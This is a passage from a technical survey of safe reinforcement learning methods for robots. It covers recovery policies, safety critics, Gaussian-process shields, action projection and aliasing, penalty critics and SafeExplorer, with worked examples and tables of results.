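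From a safe state, the best recovery policy never fails, so its risk is 0. From a dead end, it fails within H steps, so its discounted risk is at least γᴴ⁻¹. An action that leads into a dead end is discounted by one more step, so its value is at least γᴴ, while an action that leads to a safe state has a value of 0. Refusing every action with a value of γᴴ or more therefore keeps the agent out of dead ends and blocks no safe action. With a discount of 0.8 and H = 5, the threshold is about 0.33.

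Random disturbances remove this clean separation, because even the best recovery policy then has some risk in a safe state. The proof doesn't cover errors in a learned critic either. Zhang and colleagues recommend a small threshold to allow for both the disturbances and the critic's errors.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the training to deal with unfamiliar actions. An ordinary critic update may need the value of a next action that isn't in the log. DEA-RRL instead estimates the next state's value from recorded actions, using expectile regression, a kind of averaging that can give safer outcomes more weight. The recovery policy may still choose an unrecorded action, since an action that might be safe is better than one known to be fatal. When they restricted the policy to recorded actions, it became unsafe. After this offline training, they froze the critic and the recovery policy so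 that the task policy could learn in an environment that didn't keep changing.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a target without entering forbidden areas. Any violation ended the episode. The thresholds were adjusted to give the methods similar levels of safety.

| Task | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, DEA-RRL | Test reward, Recovery RL | Test reward, DEA-RRL |
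|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 92 | 86 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 408 | 236 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 1,006 | 786 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 546 | 706 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

DEA-RRL's largest gains are in reward, as expected from a filter that blocks fewer harmless states. Its safety results are mixed. It had more training violations than Recovery RL on DoggoGoal1, and its final policy violated the constraint more often on DynamicEnv (1.8% against none) and CarGoal1 (9.1% against 4.3%). The comparison may also favour DEA-RRL, because Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL's critic as evaluating the task policy alone. The original critic evaluates the mixture of task and recovery policies, which should usually be less dangerous than an unfiltered task policy.

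Because the recovery system doesn't depend on the task policy, Zhang and colleagues could also attach it to policies that SAC had already trained. On PointGoal1, this cut the violation rate over 500 test episodes from 75.3% to zero, while reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. On CarGoal1, the rate fell from 73% to 2.8%, but reward dropped by about half.

The offline data would be hard to collect on a real robot. It came from two million transitions, a hundred times as many as in the largest Recovery RL logs. Half of the transitions were from SAC training and half from random actions. In the same experiments, unprotected SAC had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations per task during training.

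### Certifying a way back with Gaussian processes

A recovery system can also work without a learned safety critic. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) accepts an action only if a known backup controller could very likely bring the system back afterwards. The designer supplies this controller and an invariant set, a region within the limits where the controller can keep the system forever despite bounded disturbances.

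The system learns the remaining dynamics with Gaussian processes, which predict each state variable's next change and a variance that is large where data is scarce. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield predicts its result and then up to N further steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states. If every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. This resembles a predictive safety filter, except that the backup controller is fixed, so the shield doesn't search for a sequence of actions.

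Suppose the check at step t is right with probability at least 1 − εₜ. If the system starts in the invariant set, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T)

When the shield rejects an action, the backup controller follows the way back that the last accepted check established with high probability. If the check at step t is wrong with probability εₜ, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least 1 − Σεₜ, which is about 0.9 for 1,000 steps with εₜ = 10⁻⁴.

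The bound depends on the quality of the models. Both the dynamics and the backup controller must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The Gaussian processes must be calibrated, so that their errors stay within a known multiple of their variance, and this holds only with probability 1 − δ. The predicted states must also be approximately normally distributed.

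Even then, the published formula seems to make the ellipsoids too small, because it sets their size from the normal distribution of a single variable. For εₜ = 10⁻⁴, this gives a radius of 3.72 standard deviations, but with two state variables, about one state in a thousand falls outside an ellipse of that size, rather than one in ten thousand. The shield also checks several predicted steps, and the state can fall outside the ellipsoid at any of them. A designer who wants the bound to hold as stated would need to allow for the number of variables and steps.

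Calculating the ellipsoids is faster than simulation, which would need about 46,000 sampled trajectories for every action to establish a risk of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, including pole balancing, driving and steering around obstacles, with five runs each. At the end of training, the measured safety probability was 1 on every task. However, violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated, so the guarantee doesn't cover early exploration, when a new machine may need it most.

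On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps and earned the full reward for doing so, but the task policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small invariant set around it, and note that finding larger sets for such robots is an open problem. The controller also came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so using this method on a real robot with unknown dynamics would require another way to obtain that approximation.

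### RECREG and the backup policy's own safe set

In a later paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli learn the backup policy as well. They train it to minimise the probability of ever violating the constraint, counting early and late violations equally. At step t, the system accepts an action if the risk of taking it once and then following the backup policy is below εₜ. The critic that estimates this risk is the one that allows the agent onto the ledge in the earlier example. As the backup policy improves, the filter can accept more actions, even while the task policy is still poor.

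The method also handles rules that depend on past events. A small automaton records which parts of a rule the agent has met or broken, and the policies use the automaton's state together with the state of the environment.

As with the Gaussian-process shield, the thresholds must add up to the total risk ε the designer will accept. A total of 0.05 over 100 steps, split evenly, allows only 0.0005 per step. That would close the ledge again, because even the backup policy has a risk of 0.02 there. Goodall and Belardinelli find an even split too cautious in most cases. They suggest subtracting only each action's immediate risk from the total and carrying the remainder forward.

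The paper's safety theorem seems to need a slightly stricter condition. It assumes that the backup policy's risk from the starting state is below ε and that the thresholds add up to at most ε. But if the backup policy acts first and incurs most of the risk it is allowed, the task policy's later risk adds to that, and the total can approach 2ε. This isn't a problem if the backup policy has almost no risk from the starting state.

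RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the system checks an action:

| Mode | How it estimates the risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Estimates the transition probabilities by counting | After enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free | Learns the risk over a fixed number of steps | In the limit, as learning converges |

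All three proofs are for finite numbers of states and actions. When the probabilities are unknown, the system also relies on an action's danger showing within a fixed horizon H*. In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H*/ε′)² times the number of states, where ε′ is the allowed modelling error. For a horizon of 10, an error of 0.001 and 100 states, this product is ten billion, leaving out a logarithmic term and constant factors. The pairs include actions that lead straight to failure, so nobody could meet this condition by exploring on a machine that can break.

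In small simulated environments such as grid worlds and a version of Pacman, RECREG did much better than this worst case. Over ten random seeds, it reached the required safety probability in almost every task, and most of the shortfalls were in larger state spaces. Recovery RL and the other methods were less consistent or earned less reward. In a separate comparison, the exact mode reached its target on three of four tasks and came close on the fourth (0.951 against a target of 0.96, standard error 0.009).

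For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns a compressed model of the environment and trains policies inside it. Before accepting an action, the system uses this model to simulate the action followed by the backup policy many times, and averages the predicted violations. On the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five seeds, RECREG earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate. They also tested it on Safety Gym using camera images. The guarantees extend to this version only if the learned model is accurate enough, so for continuous actions the evidence is mainly experimental.

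### SEVI and the evidence behind a risk estimate

Shithil and Liu designed SEVI for the problems of unfamiliar actions and missing recovery examples on physical robots. Its critic outputs four numbers for each proposed action. One becomes the estimated risk. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how well the data support that estimate, and give the uncertainty

β / (ν(α − 1))

Here ν represents the strength of the evidence. If α = 3 and β = 2, the uncertainty is 0.1 when ν = 10 and 1 when ν = 1. In the USB task, the system starts a recovery if the estimated risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45. An action with an estimated risk of 0.2 would therefore trigger a recovery when ν = 1 but not when ν = 10.

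The network learns these numbers, so it could still make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty in a new situation. Training discourages this by penalising strong evidence for a prediction that is far off. Shithil and Liu also trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one region where failures occurred, and its uncertainty there fell as the data increased. Estimating risk and uncertainty together took 2.6 milliseconds on the robot, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a group of separately trained critics.

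The recovery policy learned from 150 human demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. In the main comparison, an SQRL-style critic used this same recovery policy. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the new critic and switching rule, not of the demonstrations, and it doesn't compare SEVI with the original Recovery RL. The table gives the average number of unsafe events in a training run:

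| Task | SQRL-style critic | SEVI, risk only | SEVI, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 35 | 32 | 15 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the uncertainty rule, which refuses actions that have too little evidence behind them. Without it, the new critic was no better than the old one in simulation and only slightly better on the robot. The final USB policy also succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 68% for the SQRL-style critic. The robot results are averages over three training sessions of three hours each, so they are less certain than the simulated ones, which use five runs.

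Shithil and Liu say that SEVI can't guarantee zero violations. Control can switch back and forth near a failure early in training, and the recovery policy doesn't optimize for the shortest correction. SEVI also doesn't check the recovery action. When it intervenes because a situation is unfamiliar, the human demonstrations may not cover that situation either.

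## Training the task policy when its actions are overridden

When a filter intervenes, a time step has two actions, the one the task policy proposed and the one the system executed. A learning algorithm normally stores a transition (s, a, r, s′) with only one action, and storing the wrong one can leave the task policy proposing the same unsafe action throughout training.

The correct action to store depends on whether a method treats the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. Recovery RL treats it as part of the environment, so it trains its task policy on the proposed action. Methods that build a projection into the policy network treat the filter as part of the policy, so they train their critic on the executed action.

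### Proposed or executed

Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the learner stores the transition with the braking action, the critic learns the value of braking but gets no data on driving forward. Its estimate for driving forward may stay high, so the task policy proposes it again. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this by relabelling the transition, storing the proposed action with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced. The critic then learns that proposing to drive forward in this state leads to a stop.

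With relabelling, the task policy learns in an environment with altered dynamics:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise

Here Q is the safety critic and ε is the risk threshold. Any standard algorithm can learn in this environment without modification. But the environment changes whenever training updates the safety critic or the recovery policy, so an old transition may reflect how an earlier filter handled a proposed action that the current filter would handle differently.

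When the filter belongs to the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. Write Φ(s, u) for the action the system executes when the task policy proposes u. Every action has to pass through Φ before it reaches the critic, including the next action in the critic's training target:

r + γ Q(s′, Φ(s′, u′))

Mixing the two conventions causes problems. If a program stores executed actions but evaluates the critic at unfiltered proposals, it relies on value estimates for actions the critic has no data on.

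| Learner | Action to store | How the task policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value critic, filter in the environment | Proposed | From the critic's slope at the proposed action |
| Action-value critic, filter in the policy | Executed | From the critic's slope at the executed action, passed back through the filter |
| Random policy with a state-value critic | Proposed | By making proposals with better-than-expected returns more likely |

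Storing both actions takes little memory and lets a designer switch between the conventions. Some of the remedies below also need both.

### Action aliasing

Suppose only actions up to 0.5 are safe in some state, and the filter projects anything larger onto 0.5. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 then lead to the same executed action, next state and expected return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and analyses how it affects learning under each convention.

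Suppose the safety layer replaces every proposed action above 0.5 with 0.5, and the return from executing action a is −(a − 0.3)², so the best action is 0.3. An exact critic of proposed actions then has a value of −0.04 and a slope of zero for every proposal above 0.5. A policy that proposes 0.9 gets no gradient toward smaller proposals, so the system keeps executing 0.5 even though 0.3 is safe and has a higher return. If the best action were 0.8, the flat region would do no harm, because every proposal above 0.5 would lead to the best safe action, 0.5.

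With two action components, projection removes only part of the signal. Take a flat boundary with unit normal n = (0.8, 0.6), where safe actions satisfy n·a ≤ b. An unsafe proposal u becomes

Φ(u) = u − (n·u − b)n

The Jacobian of this projection is a matrix that describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. Its rows are (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by (0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 0), so moving the proposal straight towards or away from the boundary does not affect the executed action. Multiplying it by (−0.6, 0.8), the direction along the boundary, gives the same vector back.

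Suppose the critic's gradient at the executed action is (−1, −0.5), with a component of 1.1 into the safe set and 0.2 along the boundary. Multiplying by the Jacobian leaves only the part along the boundary, so the task policy receives (−0.12, 0.16). If the nearest safe action is a corner where two boundaries meet, small changes in the proposed action generally don't change the executed action, so the Jacobian is zero and the policy receives no gradient.

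A recovery policy causes aliasing in every direction of the action space. If the policy is deterministic, every proposal the filter rejects in a given state leads to the same recovery action. The critic is therefore flat over the rejected region, and differentiating through the switch gives a zero gradient there.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions, then improved a deterministic policy for 50 steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter projected to a safe action that was not the best one. When the filter was part of the policy, the policy did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

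### When the two conventions agree

The two conventions have the same best possible return. In both, the task policy proposes an action, the filter changes it if necessary, and the system executes the result. The filter does not change safe proposals, so any safe policy is available under either convention. Markgraf and colleagues use this to prove that the optimal value functions are equal. They assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, which makes the nearest safe action unique.

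For some algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) draws its actions from a probability distribution, and its critic estimates only the value of states. It estimates an advantage Â, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and updates the policy in the direction

Â ∇θ log π(u | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The rewards and states are the same under both conventions, so Â is too.

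The probability in this formula has to be that of the proposed action u. If the policy proposes actions from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, and the limit is 0.5, about 69% of the executed actions are exactly 0.5, so the ordinary density formula no longer applies to them. Markgraf and colleagues rely on a proof by Gros and others that using the proposed action's probability gives an unbiased gradient. Using the executed action's probability under the original distribution may partly explain why the arm of Pham and colleagues failed to master its task when it learned only from corrected actions.

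Random proposals reduce aliasing but don't remove it. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of proposals fall below 0.5, where the learner can discover that smaller actions do better. With a mean of 0.9, only about 2% do.

The conventions differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as DDPG and its successor TD3. If the filter is in the environment, the task policy follows

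∇θπ(s) · ∇u Q(s, u)

If the filter is in the policy, it follows

∇θπ(s) · ∇uΦ(s, u) · ∇a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = Φ(s, u)

With exact critics, these two gradients would be equal, because the value of a proposal is by definition the value of the action it turns into. Learned critics are only approximate, however. If the filter is in the environment, a neural network critic may smooth out the sharp bend at 0.5 and leave a slope beyond it that leads back to the safe set. If the filter is in the policy, the Jacobian removes the gradient in that direction, however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the filter is in the policy. Their analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, whose changes to the basic policy gradient would need separate derivations.

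### Penalising interventions

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − w‖u − Φ(s, u)‖²

The designer chooses the weight w. With w = 1 and a limit of 0.5, a proposal of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.16 and a proposal of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.01. The critic is no longer flat, so its gradient can move the task policy back towards the safe set.

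This does not work when the filter is part of the policy, because the critic's gradient still has to pass through the Jacobian. The usual alternative is to subtract the same penalty from the task policy's objective at each sampled state. For a flat boundary, the gradient of this term is −2w(n·u − b)n, which lies in the direction that projection removes. This gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary, so it can move a proposal to the edge of the safe set but not inside it. The penalty also does not account for corrections at later steps.

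Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the discounted total of present and future penalties:

Q_pen(s, u) = w‖u − Φ(s, u)‖² + γ E[Q_pen(s′, u′)]

The task policy then follows

∇θπ · ∇uΦ · ∇a Q − ∇θπ · ∇u Q_pen

The second term bypasses the projection. It can also lead the policy to choose an action well inside the safe set if that action avoids later corrections.

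These penalties need not lower the best attainable return, because a policy that proposes the best safe action directly is never penalized. However, exploration noise causes penalties when the policy acts near the boundary. If the policy's mean is exactly at the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, half of its proposals are unsafe and the average penalty is 0.02w per step. A large weight w can therefore drive the policy away from the boundary even where the best action lies on it.

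### How the remedies performed

Markgraf and colleagues tested both conventions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives average returns with TD3, using the best weight for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

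| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample penalty | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Some runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, which fits the analysis of aliasing. Both remedies for the filter-in-policy version improved its returns on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty.

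That comparison is slightly biased towards putting the filter in the policy, because it uses the better of two remedies for that approach, each tried with four weights, but only one remedy with four weights for the alternative. Differentiating through the projection also made training about 3.6 to 12 times slower.

The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, where the best action often lies inside the safe set. The per-sample penalty did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and reaching the boundary is enough.

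Penalties can also make a policy too cautious. On the energy task, reward penalty weights of 1 and 2 eliminated filter interventions, but returns fell to between −21 and −23. On the pendulum, raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. A low intervention count is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is working well.

Without a remedy, the two conventions gave the same results with A2C, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 without a penalty, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the best per-sample penalty, so aliasing can badly hurt stochastic policies too. In navigation, every remedy made A2C slightly worse. The published A2C results for the per-sample penalty on the energy task are identical to those for TD3, probably because of a copying error.

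### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Even if learning goes well, the filter might rule out policies that would have earned more. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and changes nothing else, does not lower the return below that of the best policy that never fails. The theorem also assumes that:

- every episode starts in the largest safe set;
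- the dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time;
- rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the safe set during training. An algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, provided its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the resulting policy's return is within a small ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve.

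The main step of the proof compares two equations for the best value of a state. In the filtered environment, the learner chooses among all proposals:

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where φ is the filter and s′ is the state that follows the executed action. In the original problem, a safe policy chooses among safe actions only:

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

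The filter φ outputs only safe actions and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the two maximums are over the same set of executed actions. Discounting guarantees that the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal. The proof doesn't use the distance between proposed and executed actions, so it covers filters that switch to a fallback policy as well as filters that project.

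Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained the task policy with SAC behind one of two filters, both of which used a learned fallback policy. The first filter checked each proposed action with a learned value function. The second simulated the action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted it only if the car could slow almost to a stop.

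Over five random seeds, the simulation-based filter had no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or Constrained Policy Optimization. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered agent. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also led to faster learning and a higher final return, possibly because driving fast near the wall is risky and the filter kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes. Learning sped up less on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles.

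These results show that a good approximate filter can cause little or no loss of return, but they do not test the theorem directly. Neither filter is known to be perfect, and finite training runs can't establish the best possible return. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. They leave out the fallback policies' training, which took two million steps in simulation.

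### What an over-strict filter takes away

The theorem depends on the filter leaving every safe action unchanged. Suppose a robot 0.2 units wide can reach its goal in 10 steps through a gap 0.3 units wide, or in 30 steps by a detour. It earns 100 points on arrival, with a discount of 0.95 per step. Driving through the middle of the gap is safe, with 0.05 units of clearance on each side. The gap is the better route, with a return of about 59.9, compared with 21.5 for the detour.

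A filter that requires a margin of 0.1 on each side will never let the robot through. Training can still be perfectly safe, but the best policy the learner can find under this filter is the detour. Further training cannot recover the other 38.4 points. A designer can avoid the loss only by reducing the margin, perhaps after improving the model or the sensors that made it necessary.

### Why aliasing and the theorem are compatible

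The theorem describes the return of the best policy, but aliasing can make that policy harder to find. In the one-dimensional example, the best return in the filtered environment is 0, earned by proposing 0.3. This is also the best return any safe policy can earn, as the theorem implies. A deterministic policy that starts at 0.9 can still get stuck with a return of −0.04 because the critic is flat around 0.9.

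The theorem's convergence claim doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee, such as tabular Q-learning that keeps trying every action. Such a learner would eventually try 0.3 and find that it is better. Neural-network methods that follow a local gradient generally have no such guarantee. A designer who sees poor returns behind a filter should therefore check whether the filter is too strict and whether the policy is stuck in a flat region.

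### SafeExplorer and mixed policies

Recovery RL uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from old data and from data that other policies produced. PPO is on-policy, so each update requires recent data from the policy it is improving. If a recovery policy acts for part of an episode, the data from that part does not come from the task policy. Daneshmand and colleagues designed SafeExplorer to correct the PPO update for this.

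In SafeExplorer, a fixed recovery policy takes over whenever a simulated robot's height or tilt leaves a region around its normal standing pose. The region grows during training, so the task policy gradually gets more freedom. Write M for the states inside the region. The gradient of the expected return from the two policies together is

E[ ( Σₜ 1(sₜ ∈ M) ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) · R ]

where R is the return of the whole episode and 1(sₜ ∈ M) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The probability of an episode is a product of factors for the environment, the task policy and the recovery policy, and only the task policy's factors depend on θ. The update therefore masks out the recovery steps but keeps their effect on the return, so the task policy still learns from the decisions that led to a recovery.

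A standard alternative, importance sampling, reweights each recovery step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This ratio is undefined if the recovery policy is deterministic. With random recovery policies, Daneshmand and colleagues found that its variance could be up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than with masking.

Relabelling has been described as sound for Recovery RL but as a source of bias in an on-policy update. The amount of bias depends on which action's probability the update uses. If it uses the recovery action's, it changes the probability of an action that the task policy never chose, and the error does not average out. If it uses that of the task policy's overridden proposal, the return does not depend on the proposal, so its contribution averages to zero and only adds noise, which masking removes.

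Masking works this way only if the state alone triggers the recovery. In Recovery RL, the trigger also depends on the proposed action, so a different proposal might not have triggered it. Masking the overridden steps would discard useful information about which proposals are accepted, so an on-policy learner with this kind of trigger should train on those steps, using the proposed action.

When a recovery succeeds after k steps, SafeExplorer sets the value at the start of the recovery to γᵏ times the value at re-entry, because training counts no task reward in between. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step recovery to a state with a value of 100 gives the starting state a value of about 82. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate recovery actions, but only those from recoveries that returned the robot to the region. Daneshmand and colleagues call this filter an outcome gate.

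The experiments used three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. Ant was the hardest case because its recovery policy was the least reliable.

| Method on Ant | Final reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 259 | 37,600 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 76 | 51,987 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1,153 | 838 |
| PPO with an adjustable cost penalty | 1,530 | 3,586 |
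| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

SafeExplorer earned far more reward than the other methods, with about as many falls as Constrained Policy Optimization. The poor result for Recovery RL applies only to the adapted version, which uses SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery policy but not Recovery RL's original off-policy algorithm.

The outcome gate appears to have mattered most on Ant, where SafeExplorer reached the target reward of 2,250 on all ten seeds, while versions without the gate reached it on at most two. Although 91.3% of recovery interventions on Ant ended without a fall, copying every recovery action would also teach the task policy the actions that led to falls.

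Masking the gradient alone gave the lowest reward of any variant (1,982) on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Masking corrects the bias by removing all the recovery steps from the policy update, and the other two changes make up for the information lost with those steps.

The advantage over PPO also shrinks when the count includes falls from training the recovery policy. During task training alone, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on the four-legged Go1. With recovery training included, these figures drop to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The method needs a reasonably good recovery policy. On another robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without recovery.

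### Filtering in training, in use, or in both

A designer can use a filter only during training, only after deployment, or both. None of these studies compares all three options under the same conditions, but together they show what can go wrong with each.

A filter added only after training does not make exploration safe, and the task policy has not learned how to act when the filter intervenes. In the example with the narrow gap, a policy trained without the filter heads for the gap, the filter stops it at the entrance, and it may stay there and get no reward. A policy trained with the filter would have learned to take the detour. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of policies that repeatedly propose unsafe actions and trigger the filter, making the system switch back and forth. When Zhang and colleagues added DEA-RRL to policies trained without it, violations fell sharply, but reward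 on one task dropped by about half.

Removing a filter after training is risky because the task policy may have learned to rely on corrections. If it proposes 0.9 because the filter always turns this into 0.5, the system will execute 0.9 once the filter is gone. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, TD3 with the filter in the environment and no penalty still needed about 194 interventions per episode after training. The best-performing penalty reduced this to about 46, still too many to trust the policy without the filter.

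Daneshmand and colleagues tested this dependence by switching off the recovery policy after training. On Ant, SafeExplorer still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times during the evaluation, while the next-best variant earned 1,215 and fell 460 times. On Go1, where the recovery policy had still been acting on about 5% of steps late in training, SafeExplorer's reward dropped.

They also prove a limit on how much the expected return can change when the recovery policy is removed:

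2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value, and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the region on its own. With γ = 0.99, the limit is useful only if β is below 1%. Because it applies to return and not to the number of falls, it can't justify removing the recovery policy from a machine that a fall could damage.

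The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers only the case where the same filter is used in both phases. The task policy can then rely on the filter without harm, because the filter is always there. If someone later tightens a margin or retrains the recovery policy, the task policy will act in a different environment from the one it learned in, so the new combination needs testing before use.

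## Choosing between projection, recovery and a combination

The choice between a safety layer and a recovery policy depends mostly on what the designer can measure and predict. Projection suits a plant with well-placed thermometers and a smooth response, while learned recovery is a better fit for a gripper that can knock over a glass visible only through a camera. Three designs from 2026 combine elements of both, and each addresses a different weakness of the original methods.

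### A hard filter is only as reliable as its model

A hard filter blocks every action that fails its check, but the check relies on a model of what the action will do and on a set of states that the designer believes to be safe. If either is wrong, the machine can crash even when the filter works as designed.

Suppose a filter is designed for a car that can slow down by 1 unit of speed per unit of time, but on a wet floor the brakes manage only 0.8. At speed 0.6, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 0.18, so it lets the car come that close to the wall before braking fully. The car needs 0.225 and hits the wall at a speed of about 0.27. The filter accepted every action until the crash became unavoidable.

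Learning the safe set doesn't remove this dependence. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested two learned filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables while a learned adversary disturbed it. One filter switched to a fallback policy only at the estimated edge of the safe set, and kept the robot safe in 38% of 50 trials, versus 16% with no filter. The other corrected the action earlier and by smaller amounts, and kept the robot safe in all 50. With an exact safety value, either filter would have kept the robot safe wherever it started in the safe set, so the gap probably comes from errors in the learned value, which do the most harm when a filter waits until the last moment to intervene.

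### What projection preserves

If an arm with seven joints is about to exceed one limit, projection changes its action along one direction and leaves the other six directions unchanged. A recovery policy replaces all seven components of the action, including those that were advancing the task.

Projection can also be proved safe in some cases. If the designer can bound the model's error, and the constraint keeps the system in a controlled-invariant set, then satisfying one inequality at each step guarantees safety. Barrier functions and predictive filters work this way when the dynamics are known. Even without a proof, an engineer can inspect the linear model. If it predicts that more cooling water will raise the temperature, the engineer can tell that something is wrong with the data without overheating the plant.

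Projection causes action aliasing, but the penalties that Markgraf and colleagues tested can restore much of the lost learning signal, so aliasing is seldom a reason to reject projection.

### What learned recovery can handle

A safety layer can do little if no measured signal changes smoothly as danger approaches. A stack of blocks counts as safe until it topples, and no single pixel in a camera image has a safe limit. A safety critic needs only a label such as "toppled", and it can learn the risk of a push even if the fall comes ten steps later.

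The smallest correction can also be the wrong one. If a gripper is leaning on a stack, pushing slightly less may only delay the fall, while lifting the gripper away removes the danger. A recovery policy can choose to lift the gripper, even though that is very different from the original action.

In exchange, the designer has to collect examples of constraint violations and accept a recovery policy that may fail. Repairs such as those of Goodall and Belardinelli come with proofs that hold only under conditions a camera-guided arm rarely meets.

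### SafeRL-Kit's comparison, and why it is now history

Zhang and colleagues, the team behind the Unrolling Safety Layer, ran both original methods in one software framework, SafeRL-Kit, and published the results at the AAAI conference in 2023. Every method used the same learning algorithm, TD3, and five random seeds. The six simulated tasks were:

- a four-legged robot running under a speed limit;
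- a cart balancing a pole, with a limit on angular velocity;
- a quadrotor following a circle inside a permitted area;
- a point robot crossing a field of hazards;
- an arm pushing one cube without hitting another;
- a car driving in traffic.

Each cell below gives the final return, then the share of training steps that were unsafe. The Lagrangian method uses an adjustable safety penalty.

| Task | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian method | Unrolling Safety Layer | No safety method |
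|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 936; 8.0% | 966; 8.3% | 897; 8.0% | 966; 0.6% | 1,382; 62.6% |
| Pole balancing | 223; 18.3% | 204; 16.6% | 232; 9.1% | 228; 1.8% | 238; 20.0% |
| Quadrotor | 206; 39.4% | 229; 25.1% | 241; 12.2% | 242; 5.4% | 249; 42.2% |
| Point robot | 13.6; 5.8% | 12.2; 6.4% | 12.3; 4.3% | 6.4; 3.1% | 13.7; 12.8% |
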